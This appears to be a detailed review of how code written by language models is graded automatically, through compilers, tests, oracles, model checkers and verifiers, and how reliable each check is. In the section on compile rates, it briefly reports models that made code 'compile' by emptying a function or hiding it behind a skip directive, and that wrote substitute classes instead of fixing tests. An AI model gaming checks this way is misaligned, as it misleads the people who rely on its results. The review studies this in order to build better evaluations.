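# Automated Grading of Code Written by Language Models: Compilers, Tests, Model Checkers and Their Reliability

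## What an automated code grader does, and why large experiments need one

An automated code grader is a program that evaluates other programs without a person reading them. University courses use graders to mark programming homework, and researchers in automated program repair, which builds tools for fixing bugs, have depended on them for more than a decade. A newer and much larger supply of code comes from large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, including source code, and write new text on request. A model can write a sorting function in seconds, and a researcher who sends the same request a thousand times gets a thousand functions, many of them different and some of them wrong. To find out how often the model succeeds, whether a newer model does better, or how many of the functions contain security holes, the researcher needs every function graded.

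A typical grader runs a series of older tools that engineers built to check their own work: parsers, compilers, test suites, static analyzers, model checkers and program verifiers. Each checks something different. The tools that need the least compute usually run first, since there is no point in testing a program that does not compile.

### One program, step by step

*How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of why one check is seldom enough. OpenAI's GPT-4 was asked to write a C program that prompts the user for two numbers and calculates their sum. It answered with a few lines that look fine.

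A model's answer is text, often with explanation around the code, so a grader first has to extract the code. A parser then breaks the code into its grammatical parts and reports an error where it violates the rules of the language, such as a missing bracket. The parser doesn't check what the program does, so a program that subtracts where it should add will still parse.

Next, a compiler translates the source code into a form that a machine can run. It checks more than grammar, for example that every name the program uses exists and that no function receives a kind of value it cannot handle. The sum program compiles. Python does not make these checks before a program runs, so graders of Python code often add a separate type checker.

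The grader can now run the program against a test suite, which is a collection of inputs, each with a check on the output. The check needs a source for the right answer, called the test oracle. Here the oracle is ordinary arithmetic, so the program should print 5 for 2 and 3, and 0 for 4 and −4. Experimenters normally use hidden tests, which the model doesn't see while it writes the code. The sum program passes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call code that passes its tests "plausible". They reserve "correct" for code that does what its users need across its whole operating domain, only part of which a finite test suite can sample.

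Some graders also use a static analyzer, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. In the sum program, it might flag the calls to scanf, the C function that reads what the user types, because programmers often misuse it. The flagged code may be correct, and the analyzer misses faults that match no known pattern.

A model checker explores the states that a program can reach, usually within limits, and looks for one that violates a stated property, such as "no addition produces a number too large to store". ESBMC, the model checker that Tihanyi and colleagues used, turns the program and the property into a single logical formula and passes it to a solver. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a run that violates the property. The sum program has such a run because a 32-bit integer can hold nothing larger than 2,147,483,647.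 When the user enters that number and then 1, the program prints −2,147,483,648. ESBMC also reported a buffer overflow, meaning a write past the end of the memory set aside, at each of the two scanf calls. A tester who tried the largest integer would also have caught the bad sum, but ESBMC found it without anyone having to think of that input.

The strictest tool is a program verifier, which accepts a program only with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. The specification states what the program must do, and a verifier needs it in a formal language. For the sum program, the specification could be that the result equals the first number plus the second. With 32-bit integers this is false for large inputs, so no proof exists. The programmer must either add a condition on the inputs or switch to integers with no upper limit. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A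 Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested models on both Dafny and Verus. Dafny uses unlimited mathematical integers, while Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, requires the programmer to deal with overflow.

Last, the grading harness records a verdict. The harness is the software around the checkers that prepares the environment, sets time limits, reads the logs and computes the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a teaching version in under thirty lines of Python. This version copies the candidate code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A program that has not finished after three seconds also scores 0. A 0 can therefore mean a wrong answer, a missing bracket, a missing library or a slow computer. Tihanyi and colleagues used four labels: no violation found, violation found, out of time, and error in the checker.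 More than a quarter of their programs were labelled "out of time", and a pass-or-fail score would have had to count these as passes or failures.

An experiment on whether models can do beginners' exercises would probably count the sum program as a success, but an experiment on security would count it as a failure.

### Four outcomes

If we know whether a piece of code is correct, we can check the grader's verdict. The grader is right when it accepts correct code or rejects incorrect code, and wrong when it accepts incorrect code or rejects correct code.

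| | The grader passes the code | The grader fails the code |
|---|---|---|
| **The code is right** | right accept | false reject |
| **The code is wrong or insecure** | false accept | right reject |

If the sum program is supposed to work for every pair of integers, accepting it after only the small-number tests is a false accept. A false reject occurs when, for example, a test requires the exact text "Sum: 5" and a correct program fails because it prints "The sum is 5".

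The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided because researchers use it in opposite senses. Tihanyi and colleagues use it for a false reject, in which a tool flags a safe program as vulnerable. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a false accept, in which a wrong patch (a set of changes to existing code) passes the tests.

A single test suite can both accept wrong repairs and reject right ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWEPatchTest* that either error can occur even when the suite fails on the buggy program and passes on the repaired one, as its author intended. Adding tests does not always help, because Wu and colleagues note that extra tests can expose missed faults while also rejecting valid alternatives.

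### Why manual review runs out

Programmers can instead grade the code by reading it, which works for a few dozen programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), two experienced teaching assistants assessed 50 of the answers by hand after a compiler and an automatic grader had marked them.

Tihanyi and colleagues had 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. A person who spent ten minutes on each program and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 28 years to read them all.

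Ten minutes is also optimistic. The programs averaged 86 lines, and *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), whose rules come from program code inspection, recommends a pace of 100 to 200 lines an hour. At that pace, the 26.6 million lines that Tihanyi and colleagues had left after removing near-duplicates would take between 67 and 133 working years to inspect. Faster readers also miss more errors. In one experiment cited in the spreadsheet paper, inspectors who went from 50 lines an hour to 200 found 62% fewer.

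ESBMC had at most 500 seconds for each program, on a machine with 192 processors. If every program had used the full 500 seconds, the job would have taken about ten days. In that worst case, the machine would have spent more than eight minutes on each program, nearly as long as the hurried human reader does. Most of the time saved comes from running 192 checks at once, day and night.

Other experiments are smaller but still too large to grade by hand. Bursuc and colleagues ran 55,397 trials of models writing formally verified code. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take four and a half years of full-time work. Yu and colleagues checked other researchers' results by re-grading 11,041 patches that had already passed their tests, which would take close to a year at the same rate. Lu and colleagues collected 82,579 patches, and *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) ran static analyzers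 over 65,663 Python programs from 73 models.

By comparison, a careful human study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covered 296 patches written by AI, or about one for every 1,100 of the C programs. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed them. In large experiments people can usually read only a sample, often a small one. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful programs for each language and source of tasks, at most 125 in all.

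### Reasons besides cost

Even with unlimited money for reviewers, an experimenter would have reason to prefer an automated grader, partly because it treats the last program the same as the first. Human attention fades, which is why the inspection rules in the spreadsheet paper limit preparation and inspection to two hours.

Another advantage is that a test suite checks code without any information about who wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 software engineers at Microsoft the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label named a junior author instead of a senior one. A second label, on whether the author had used AI, made no detectable difference. That may not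 hold everywhere, since nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and Butler and colleagues cite three earlier studies that did find a penalty. In one of them, engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-written more often than patches labelled as human-written. Experimenters can also hide the author's identity from human reviewers, as METR did, though METR concedes that maintainers may have recognised AI code by its style.

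Automated grading should also be repeatable, so that someone who doubts a result can run the same checker on the same program later, in another laboratory, and get the same verdict. In practice this holds only if the grading conditions also stay the same. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded the 500 reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug-fixing tasks. Reference solutions are known or assumed to be correct, so all 500 should have passed every time. Fifteen received different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the grading environment had no internet access.

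Speed becomes critical when the grader's verdicts are used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yan and colleagues describe how Amazon does this for coding agents, models that work through a task by running commands and editing files. When the agent stops, the system applies its changes in a clean environment, runs the tests and uses the result as the score. In two weeks the service created 3.1 million isolated environments across 122 training runs, or two to three every second, some for the agents' work and others for grading. Running the tests can still slow training. On the path that Yan and colleagues measured, it took 8 to 11% of the time of a training step with one test suite and 38% with two. Accepting wrong code also does more harm in training than in a survey, because it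 pushes the model towards writing such code.

### People are not a perfect standard either

Human review can be too inconsistent to serve as the standard for judging an automated grader. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024), 28 students each graded 40 Java assignments from an introductory course, in groups of four who marked the same work with the same written criteria. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Krippendorff advises against drawing even tentative conclusions when alpha is below 0.667, and for correctness the groups averaged 0.2. The study also included one assignment twice without telling the graders. Of the 22 graders who did not notice, only one gave it the same marks both times.

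These were mostly first-time graders giving letter grades to an open-ended project. Experts answering a narrower question would surely agree more, but they are inconsistent too. Among the patches METR gave maintainers to review were 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

So when a person and a grader disagree, either could be wrong. People's errors vary from program to program, while an automated grader makes the same mistake on every program that triggers it, however large the experiment. Yu and colleagues applied stronger tests to their 11,041 passing patches, and 2,184 of them failed. The original grading had been quick, uniform and blind to the author, yet about a fifth of its verdicts did not hold up under the stronger tests.

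## Deciding what counts as correct: choosing a test oracle

The sum program was easy to judge because everyone agrees on arithmetic. For most programs, someone has to choose a source of correct answers, and that choice determines what passing the tests means.

Researchers in software testing call this difficulty the oracle problem. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, collected 694 publications from then until 2012. According to the survey, researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with great success, but had given much less attention to checking the outputs. A computer can run a program on a million random inputs overnight, but a person or a program must then judge each output.

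Elaine Weyuker called the extreme case "non-testable programs". People write these programs to find an answer they don't already know, as when an engineer simulates how heat will spread through a new engine part.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a record of a program's inputs and outputs and returns true or false, though it may return nothing for some records. They compare it with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right (no false accepts) and complete if it accepts everything that is right (no false rejects). In general, no real oracle is both. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

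### Oracles for a sorting function

Suppose a model has written a thousand versions of a function meant to sort a list of whole numbers in ascending order. Some of them drop repeated numbers, so that 2, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2. Whether the grader detects this bug depends on the oracle.

The easiest oracle to build uses only general knowledge about software, for example that a program should not crash, hang or write outside its memory. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. Tihanyi and colleagues used one when they checked their C programs for overflows. An implicit oracle takes almost no effort to build and works on nearly any program, but the function that drops repeats passes because it never crashes.

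Most unit tests instead fix the expected output in advance. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) calls these "example tests". The programmer picks an input, such as 3, 1, 2, and writes down the correct output, 1, 2, 3. Such tests miss bugs that the examples don't trigger, so the buggy function passes unless an example includes a repeated number. Working out the answer by hand is quick for short lists but impractical for 10,000 numbers. Fixed outputs can also be too strict. If the task is to sort people by age and two of them are 40, either order may be acceptable, but a test that stores one order will reject the other.

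With a reference implementation, the grader runs a trusted program, such as Python's built-in sort, on the same input and compares the two outputs. Nobody has to write expected outputs by hand, so the grader can use many random inputs. A thousand random lists of small numbers will contain plenty of repeats, so the buggy function fails. Grading can go wrong if the reference has errors or if the inputs include cases the task never mentions. For example, if the task doesn't say what should happen when the list contains text, an attempt that handles text differently from the reference will fail, even if its behavior is equally sensible. Python already provides a reference for sorting, but for a new task somebody has to write and check one. Weyuker and Davis proposed using a second version of the program from a different team or in a different language, which they called a pseudo-oracle. When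 programmers change existing software, the previous version can serve as the reference for everything that was supposed to stay the same.

Instead of comparing against expected outputs, a grader can check properties that every right answer must have. A correct sorting function returns its output in order, with the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. Checking only the order would pass a function that always returns an empty list, and checking only the contents would pass one that returns its input untouched. Together, the two checks accept exactly one output for any list of whole numbers, and they accept both orders in the example of the people's ages. They take a few lines of code, but the grader must copy the input before calling the function. Otherwise, a function could empty the list it was given and return that same list, and it would pass because the grader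 would be comparing two empty lists. The larger problem is that few tasks have such a complete set of properties. For a tax calculator, a grader could require that the tax is never negative and never exceeds the income, but nearly every wrong amount would still pass.

Metamorphic relations, which connect the results of two or more runs of the same program, are useful when nobody knows the right answer for any single run. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates e to the power x. Few people know its value at 0.3, but the results at 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, allowing for rounding. For the sorting function, shuffling the input must leave the output unchanged. This catches a function that makes only one pass through the list, swapping neighbours that are out of order, because that function leaves 1, 2, 3 as it is but turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. The relation doesn't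 catch the function that drops repeats, or one that sorts in descending order. A second relation, that adding a number to the input must make the output one number longer, catches the dropped repeats. Someone has to think of the relations, and Barr and colleagues call automating their discovery the biggest challenge of the method.

Finally, someone can state the properties in a formal language. For an input list *a* and an output list *r*, the specification of sorting has two lines:

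- for all positions i < j in *r*, r[i] ≤ r[j]
- multiset(*r*) = multiset(*a*), where a multiset is a collection that counts repeats but ignores order

A program verifier can then try to prove both lines for every possible list. The proof covers only what the specification states, so without the second line, a function that always returns an empty list could be proved correct. Barr and colleagues name three obstacles to using formal specifications as oracles. Usually no specification exists. Those that do exist are simplified, so they may allow impossible behaviour or omit behaviour that matters. Their abstract terms can also be hard to match to a program's actual output. Nearly half of the publications in the survey (317) deal with specified oracles, although practitioners rarely write specifications.

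### Expected outputs written by language models

Most of these oracles take human effort, which is a reason to ask a language model for the tests as well as the code. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications on this practice in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*. They split a test into a prefix, which sets up the input and calls the code, and an oracle, which checks the result. Compilers and trial runs give a model useful feedback on whether its tests build and run, but determining whether the expected results are right remains an open problem.

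Most mistakes in model-written tests are in the oracle. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write complete tests from task descriptions, then traced each wrong test to its cause by hand. Across six benchmarks, 80 to 91% of the wrong tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid or illogical input. To write the expected output for a sorting test, for example, the model has to sort the list itself, without running any code.

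These percentages are shares of the wrong tests, so they don't measure how many tests were wrong. To measure this, Huang and colleagues gave models 20 fixed inputs per task and asked for the outputs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that OpenAI published in 2021, GPT-4.1-nano got 72% of the individual outputs right, but it got all 20 right on only 16% of tasks. A grader that required programs to pass all of these tests would reject correct programs on about five tasks out of six.

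To improve on this, *Nexus* has four differently instructed copies of a model criticise each proposed output. The model then writes its own solution to the task, runs the tests against it, and revises the outputs that do not match. With the larger GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the share of HumanEval tasks with fully correct outputs from 27% to 66%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the share reached only 17%. The method is also limited because a model that misread the task may misread it again when writing the solution.

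In an earlier experiment, models wrote less accurate tests when they saw incorrect code. For *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eleven models from 2023 and 2024 a task description, either alone or with a correct or incorrect solution. They counted a test as accurate if the known-correct solution passed it. On HumanEval, accuracy was 78.3% with the description alone, 80.4% with correct code added and 57.1% with incorrect code added. In a grader, a test that copies a bug from the code causes a false accept, because the buggy code passes it.

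In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (September 2026), Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs, and comparison with reference solutions showed that 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded the faults that were easy to find and kept only the hardest one for each task and model, which left 6,066. They then had models write test suites for these faults. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the reference, and detects it if the test's expected output also exposes the difference. On average, the suites triggered 32 to 39% of the faults but detected only 1 or 2%.

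Next, Hamidi and colleagues kept the inputs that triggered faults, hid the faulty code, and asked for new expected outputs based on the task description. Even then, the best result was GPT-5 mini's on one benchmark, where the share of faults detected rose from 1% to 28.6%. Most of the other gains were far smaller, and in one case detection fell to zero. Detection improved only in suites chosen for their ability to expose mutants. It did not change in suites chosen by how much of the code they ran, and Hamidi and colleagues explain this by saying that only the expected outputs had changed. That explanation is puzzling, since detection depends on expected outputs. The experiment deliberately excluded easy faults, so a model-written suite would catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

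Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, found the same weakness in large real projects. They took 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, planted faults that the projects' own tests did not catch, and had a model write tests for the changed code. Between 8 and 17% of the new tests would fail if somebody fixed the fault, and only 2.4 to 4.8% revealed it. Part of the reason is that such tools revise a failing test until it passes on the current code. That is sensible if the code is right, but if the code is wrong, the tool turns a good test into a bad one.

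An experimenter who uses a language model to write tests should have it suggest only the inputs, and should check the outputs against a reference implementation or a set of properties. If the model must also write the expected outputs, it should be given the task but not the code under test.

### Judging by disagreement

When there is no reference or complete set of properties, and no money to write either, a grader can still ask the language model to answer the same request several times and compare the programs' outputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong.

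Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a bound. Let E be the chance that a program drawn at random from the model's answers gives a wrong output on a random input. Let I, the "incoherence", be the chance that two such programs give different outputs on the same input. They can differ only if at least one is wrong, which has probability at most 2E. So I ≤ 2E, and half the measured disagreement is a lower bound on the error rate.

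In the sorting example, suppose that eight of ten programs are correct, two drop repeated numbers, and every test list contains a repeat. Two programs drawn at random with replacement disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The error rate is therefore at least half of this, 16%, which is close to the true 20%. If nine of the ten programs drop repeats, disagreement falls to 18% and the bound to 9%, although 90% of the programs are wrong. If all ten drop repeats, they never disagree, so the bound is zero although the error rate is 100%.

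Measuring how much programs differ misses the mistakes they share, because ten programs with the same bug give the same wrong output. Programs from one model are especially likely to share bugs, since they come from the same training and the same reading of an ambiguous task. N-version programming, an older technique, has the same weakness. It runs several versions of a program and takes a vote on the output, so it will choose a wrong answer if most versions share the mistake.

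Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs exposed 69% of the tasks on which a model made errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Where the programs agreed completely, the average error rate was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval. Disagreement also gave only a loose lower bound on the error rate. On MBPP the average disagreement was 12%, which guarantees an error rate of at least 6%, but the actual average was 30%.

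Disagreement did much better at ranking models. It put the 16 models in almost the same order as their real errors did, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Valentin and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reliably replace an oracle when comparing models. That may be too strong, because the tasks were short and a model that always made the same mistake would rank too high. The results also depend on temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When they raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of faulty tasks they detected rose from 54% to 81%. Anyone comparing models this way should at least keep the temperature constant.

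Sampling more programs per task also exposes more faulty tasks, but it costs more. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks for under $2 in model costs, ten exposed 72% for $9, and fifty exposed 81% for $44.

Valentin and colleagues say that the method never raises a false alarm, but their proof assumes that each input has a single right output. Sorting people by age breaks this assumption, because two correct programs can put two 40-year-olds in different orders. To use the method on such a task, an experimenter would have to treat equally good answers as the same.

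### Matching the oracle to the task

In practice a grader can combine several oracles, and adding the implicit one costs next to nothing. The table suggests where to start.

| Kind of task | Oracle to start with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short function with one right output per input, such as sorting numbers | Reference implementation on many generated inputs | Errors in the reference; inputs the task does not mention |
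| Task with many right answers, such as sorting people by age or planning a route | Properties that every right answer must have | A property that nobody thought of |
| Scientific or numerical program whose answer nobody knows | Metamorphic relations, plus a second independent implementation | Errors that satisfy every relation; mistakes common to both versions |
| Change to an existing project | Previous version for behaviour that should stay the same, fixed outputs for the new behaviour | Old bugs that the tests protect; tests stricter than the request |
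| Search for crashes and memory errors | Implicit oracle | Wrong answers from programs that run smoothly |
| Critical code with behaviour that can be stated exactly | Formal specification and a program verifier | Gaps in the specification |
| Ranking models on tasks without reference solutions | Disagreement between sampled programs | Mistakes that the programs share; several right outputs |

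## Checking that code parses, compiles and passes type checks

Nearly all of these oracles judge a program by running it. Before that, the grader has to turn the model's text into something that runs, and a program can fail at several points along the way. This C function should return the largest number in a list:

```c
int largest(const int *list, int length) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
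        if (list[i] > best) best = list[i];
    return best;
}
```

The code compiles without an error but is wrong. For a list of −3 and −1 it returns 0, because `best` starts at 0 and no negative number exceeds 0.

### What each step rejects

If the model leaves out the last brace, the parser reaches the end of the file with a block still open and reports an error. The parser does not check what names refer to, so it accepts a misspelling such as `bset` for `best`.

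The misspelled name `bset` causes an error in the compiler's front end, which analyses the source before any machine code exists, because `bset` is never declared. The front end does not check whether the model chose the right declared name. If the model writes `list[length]` instead of `list[i]`, the code compiles but reads past the end of the list.

In C the front end also checks types. A current compiler rejects a version of `largest` that returns the text "none" for an empty list, because the first line declares a whole-number return type. The original bug passes because 0 is a whole number.

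Finally, the linker joins the compiled pieces with the libraries they use. Suppose the model replaces the loop with a call to `max_of`, a function that it declares at the top of the file but never writes. The front end accepts the call because of the declaration, but the linker fails because it can't find the function. In C the linker matches names only, so if a library contains an unrelated `max_of`, the program links and gives meaningless results.

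Researchers use "compiling" for checks that stop at different stages. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) ran the compiler in a mode that ends after the front end. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) translated programs that control industrial machines into C, then required the C code to compile and link. The version with the missing `max_of` would pass the first check and fail the second.

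### Strict and lenient languages

A Python file that calls a nonexistent function still parses. The error appears only when the call runs, so tests that don't reach the call will miss it. Rust's compiler rejects the same mistake before the program runs. It also enforces ownership rules, which control which part of a program may use or free a piece of memory.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can catch more bugs at compile time because its types can state mathematical facts. A programmer could give `largest` a type requiring that the result be in the list and that no element exceed it. The version that starts at 0 would then fail to compile, since no proof that it meets the requirement exists. With an ordinary type, which only specifies that `largest` takes a list of whole numbers and returns a whole number, the same bug compiles in Lean too.

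In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 1,651 contest problems in five languages. Depending on the model, the code failed to compile in 0 to 1% of outcomes in Python, 2 to 18% in Java, 3 to 25% in C, 3 to 26% in C++ and 6 to 42% in Rust. The 42% rate in Rust came from Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters. Its Python code failed to compile in only 1% of outcomes but crashed in another 17%, in some cases because of faults that a strict compiler would have caught.

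A Python compile rate near 100% therefore carries almost no information and is not comparable to a Rust compile rate. The strongest model in the study, GPT-4.1-mini, passed 70% of the tests in Python and 67% in Rust, a much smaller gap than the weaker models' compile rates would suggest.

### Why generated code fails to compile

Many compile failures are trivial. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to sort tens of thousands of compile errors by cause, after checking that its labels exactly matched human ones on 84 to 91% of a sample. Missing imports accounted for 57% of the errors in C++ and 36% in C, where a program must include a header file for nearly everything it uses. In one example, a program uses the type `uint32_t` without including the header that defines it. Type mismatches were the most common cause in Java and Rust, at 43% each, and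 ownership errors made up another 17% in Rust.

The causes also vary by model. Of 571 C++ errors from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 532 were missing imports. GPT-oss, a larger open model, made 102 errors, and only one was a missing import. A grader that added the common headers itself would let many of Gemini's failed programs compile, but hardly any of GPT-oss's.

When models change existing projects, they often use names that the projects don't declare. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) had three models redo 212 small changes to C projects. One task was to write a function that returns the size of a table. GPT-4o and Ministral 3 called a function named `hashtable_size()`, and Qwen3-Coder read a field named `entries`. The project has neither, and its own programmer had read a field named `size`. Undeclared names like these made up 20 to 26% of the problems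 that a static analyzer reported in the models' code.

Models also invent whole libraries. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 nearly 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions. Between 3.6 and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Small models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the rate was 48% for a smaller Qwen model and 28% for a larger one.

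Tests written by models can also fail to compile. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, had three models write tests for six Java projects. When a model wrote the tests for a whole class at once, 78.89% of them compiled, compared with 82.17% when it wrote them method by method. These are averages over models from 2024, after up to five rounds in which the model saw its errors and tried again.

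The difficulty of the task can matter more than the model. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), only 56 of 240 programs compiled, and the compile rates of DeepSeek Coder, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within three percentage points of each other. Newer models still fail often on hard tasks. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), which tested models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the average failure rate was 65.9% before any feedback and 20.7% once the models could revise using the compiler's messages.

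### The verdict depends on the tool

Nepal and colleagues showed how much the choice of C standard can change a compile rate. They had three small models write repairs for 203 functions with known security holes from Big-Vul, a collection of real C and C++ code, and compiled the same repairs under different versions of the standard. With GCC 15.2's default, between 3.3 and 5.5% of the repairs compiled. With the flag for the 1989 standard, 8.8 to 10.3% did, including every repair that had compiled under the default.

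Part of the reason is that the creators of Big-Vul accidentally stripped the return type from some functions when they processed the data, and the models copied the damaged first line. The 1989 C standard treats a missing return type as `int`, while later standards forbid leaving it out. Whether such code compiles also depends on the compiler's version. Until version 14, released in 2024, GCC only warned about a missing return type or a call to an undeclared function, so an older copy would have accepted some of these repairs without any compiler flags. Older versions of GCC also often accept the program with `uint32_t`, because other standard headers include the missing one. Version 13 removed many of those indirect inclusions.

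Two good compilers can also disagree about whether a program is valid. *The FormAI Dataset* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2023) collected 112,000 C programs that GPT-3.5 wrote and GCC accepted. Clang, the other main C compiler, rejected only 786 of them (0.7%), but those programs were left out of the security analysis because it used Clang to read the code.

A compile check can reject valid programs when dependencies are missing. About 2% of the FormAI programs compiled only after the researchers installed libraries such as OpenSSL and SQLite. Without those libraries, a grader would have failed more than 2,200 valid programs. These were the more complex ones, which handled encryption, databases and parallel work. Correct code can also fail at import if hidden tests use a function name that the task never mentioned.

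Code taken out of a larger project is harder to check because it refers to types and functions defined elsewhere. Nepal and colleagues wrote a harness that reads the compiler's errors, adds a dummy declaration for each unknown name and tries again, up to six times. This is lenient, since a dummy declaration would also let a call to an invented function such as `hashtable_size()` compile. Even so, they traced about 64% of the remaining failures to causes other than the model, mostly missing project context and the stripped return types. Only 18 to 19% were malformed C written by the model.

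Whether a package name is judged to exist can depend on the date of the list used to check it. Churilov first compared the names with lists from 2025, which lacked packages that had appeared since. Early versions of the study also counted correct import names as invented when the package has a different name, as with the Python import `cv2`, which comes from the package opencv-python. Checking the live registries and correcting for import names lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

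The opposite error, accepting code that imports an invented package, becomes more likely over time. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, so a grader that checked later would find those packages. At least one of them contained malware. A grader should therefore install packages only from a fixed, dated list.

### A good first filter and a poor final score

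Once the environment is set up correctly, compiling is an excellent first check. It takes seconds, needs no oracle, and a program that fails it cannot run as written. Passing is much weaker evidence about whether a program is correct. Chen and colleagues tested eight models with four ways of generating code, and 84.0% of the 9,632 programs compiled, but only 72.1% behaved correctly. For GPT-5.5, prompted directly, 96.7% compiled and 84.4% behaved correctly. When the models were prompted directly, the gap between the two rates was 4 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had at most 20 lines, and 24 points on those with more than 80.

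One of the faulty programs, written by GPT-4o, controlled a row of four bits. At each signal, every bit should take the old value of the bit before it. The program overwrote the first bit and only then copied it onward, so the new value spread to all four. It compiled and ran to the end, and its final output was correct because a later reset had cleared the bits.

Ranking methods by compile rate can also give the wrong order. Of the four ways of generating code, the one with the highest compile rate, 90.5%, came third on correct behaviour, though within two points of the first. A fifth method, which Chen and colleagues designed, came first on both measures.

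Compile rates are even less trustworthy when a model revises its code in response to compiler errors. Nepal and colleagues fed compiler errors back to a small DeepSeek model for three rounds, and its compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. In some of the new successes, the model had replaced the function with an empty declaration or wrapped it in a directive that makes the compiler skip it. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that models working in Java sometimes responded to an error by writing a substitute class without changing the test.

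Compiler feedback can still help. In *PROBE*, two rounds of feedback on errors and failed tests lowered compile failures by 4 points on average and raised the share of tests passed by 5 points. But a high compile rate is unremarkable when the model has access to a compiler. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), a Qwen 3 model with only 4 billion parameters reached 97.4% with compiler access, and the study did not find enough evidence to call its programs correct.

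### Which programs to count

Suppose models A and B each write 1,000 programs. Of A's programs, 900 compile and half of those, 450, are correct. Of B's programs, 600 compile and 70% of those, 420, are correct. If the experimenter counts every program, A scores 45% and B scores 42%. Dropping the programs that don't compile raises A's score to 50% and B's to 70%, which puts B ahead.

Both calculations are correct. The first gives the chance that a single request produces a correct program, while the second is closer to the experience of a developer who asks again whenever the code fails to compile. With B, that developer would need 1.7 requests on average instead of 1.1, but would end up with correct code more often.

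This reasoning wrongly assumes that compile failures are spread evenly across tasks. In *PROBE*, Qwen2.5's compile failure rate rose from 13% on the easiest problems to 39% on the hardest. Dropping the failures leaves a sample with a larger share of easy problems, so B's 70% may be partly due to its code failing to compile on the hard ones.

Such reversals happen in real data. Konstantinou and colleagues counted every test that the models had generated, and their class-level counts also allow the other calculation:

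| Model | Tests that compiled | Passed, among those that compiled | Passed, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.6% | 57.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.6% | 84.7% | 55.6% |

Each column puts a different model first. GPT-4o-mini has the best compile rate and the worst result on both other measures.

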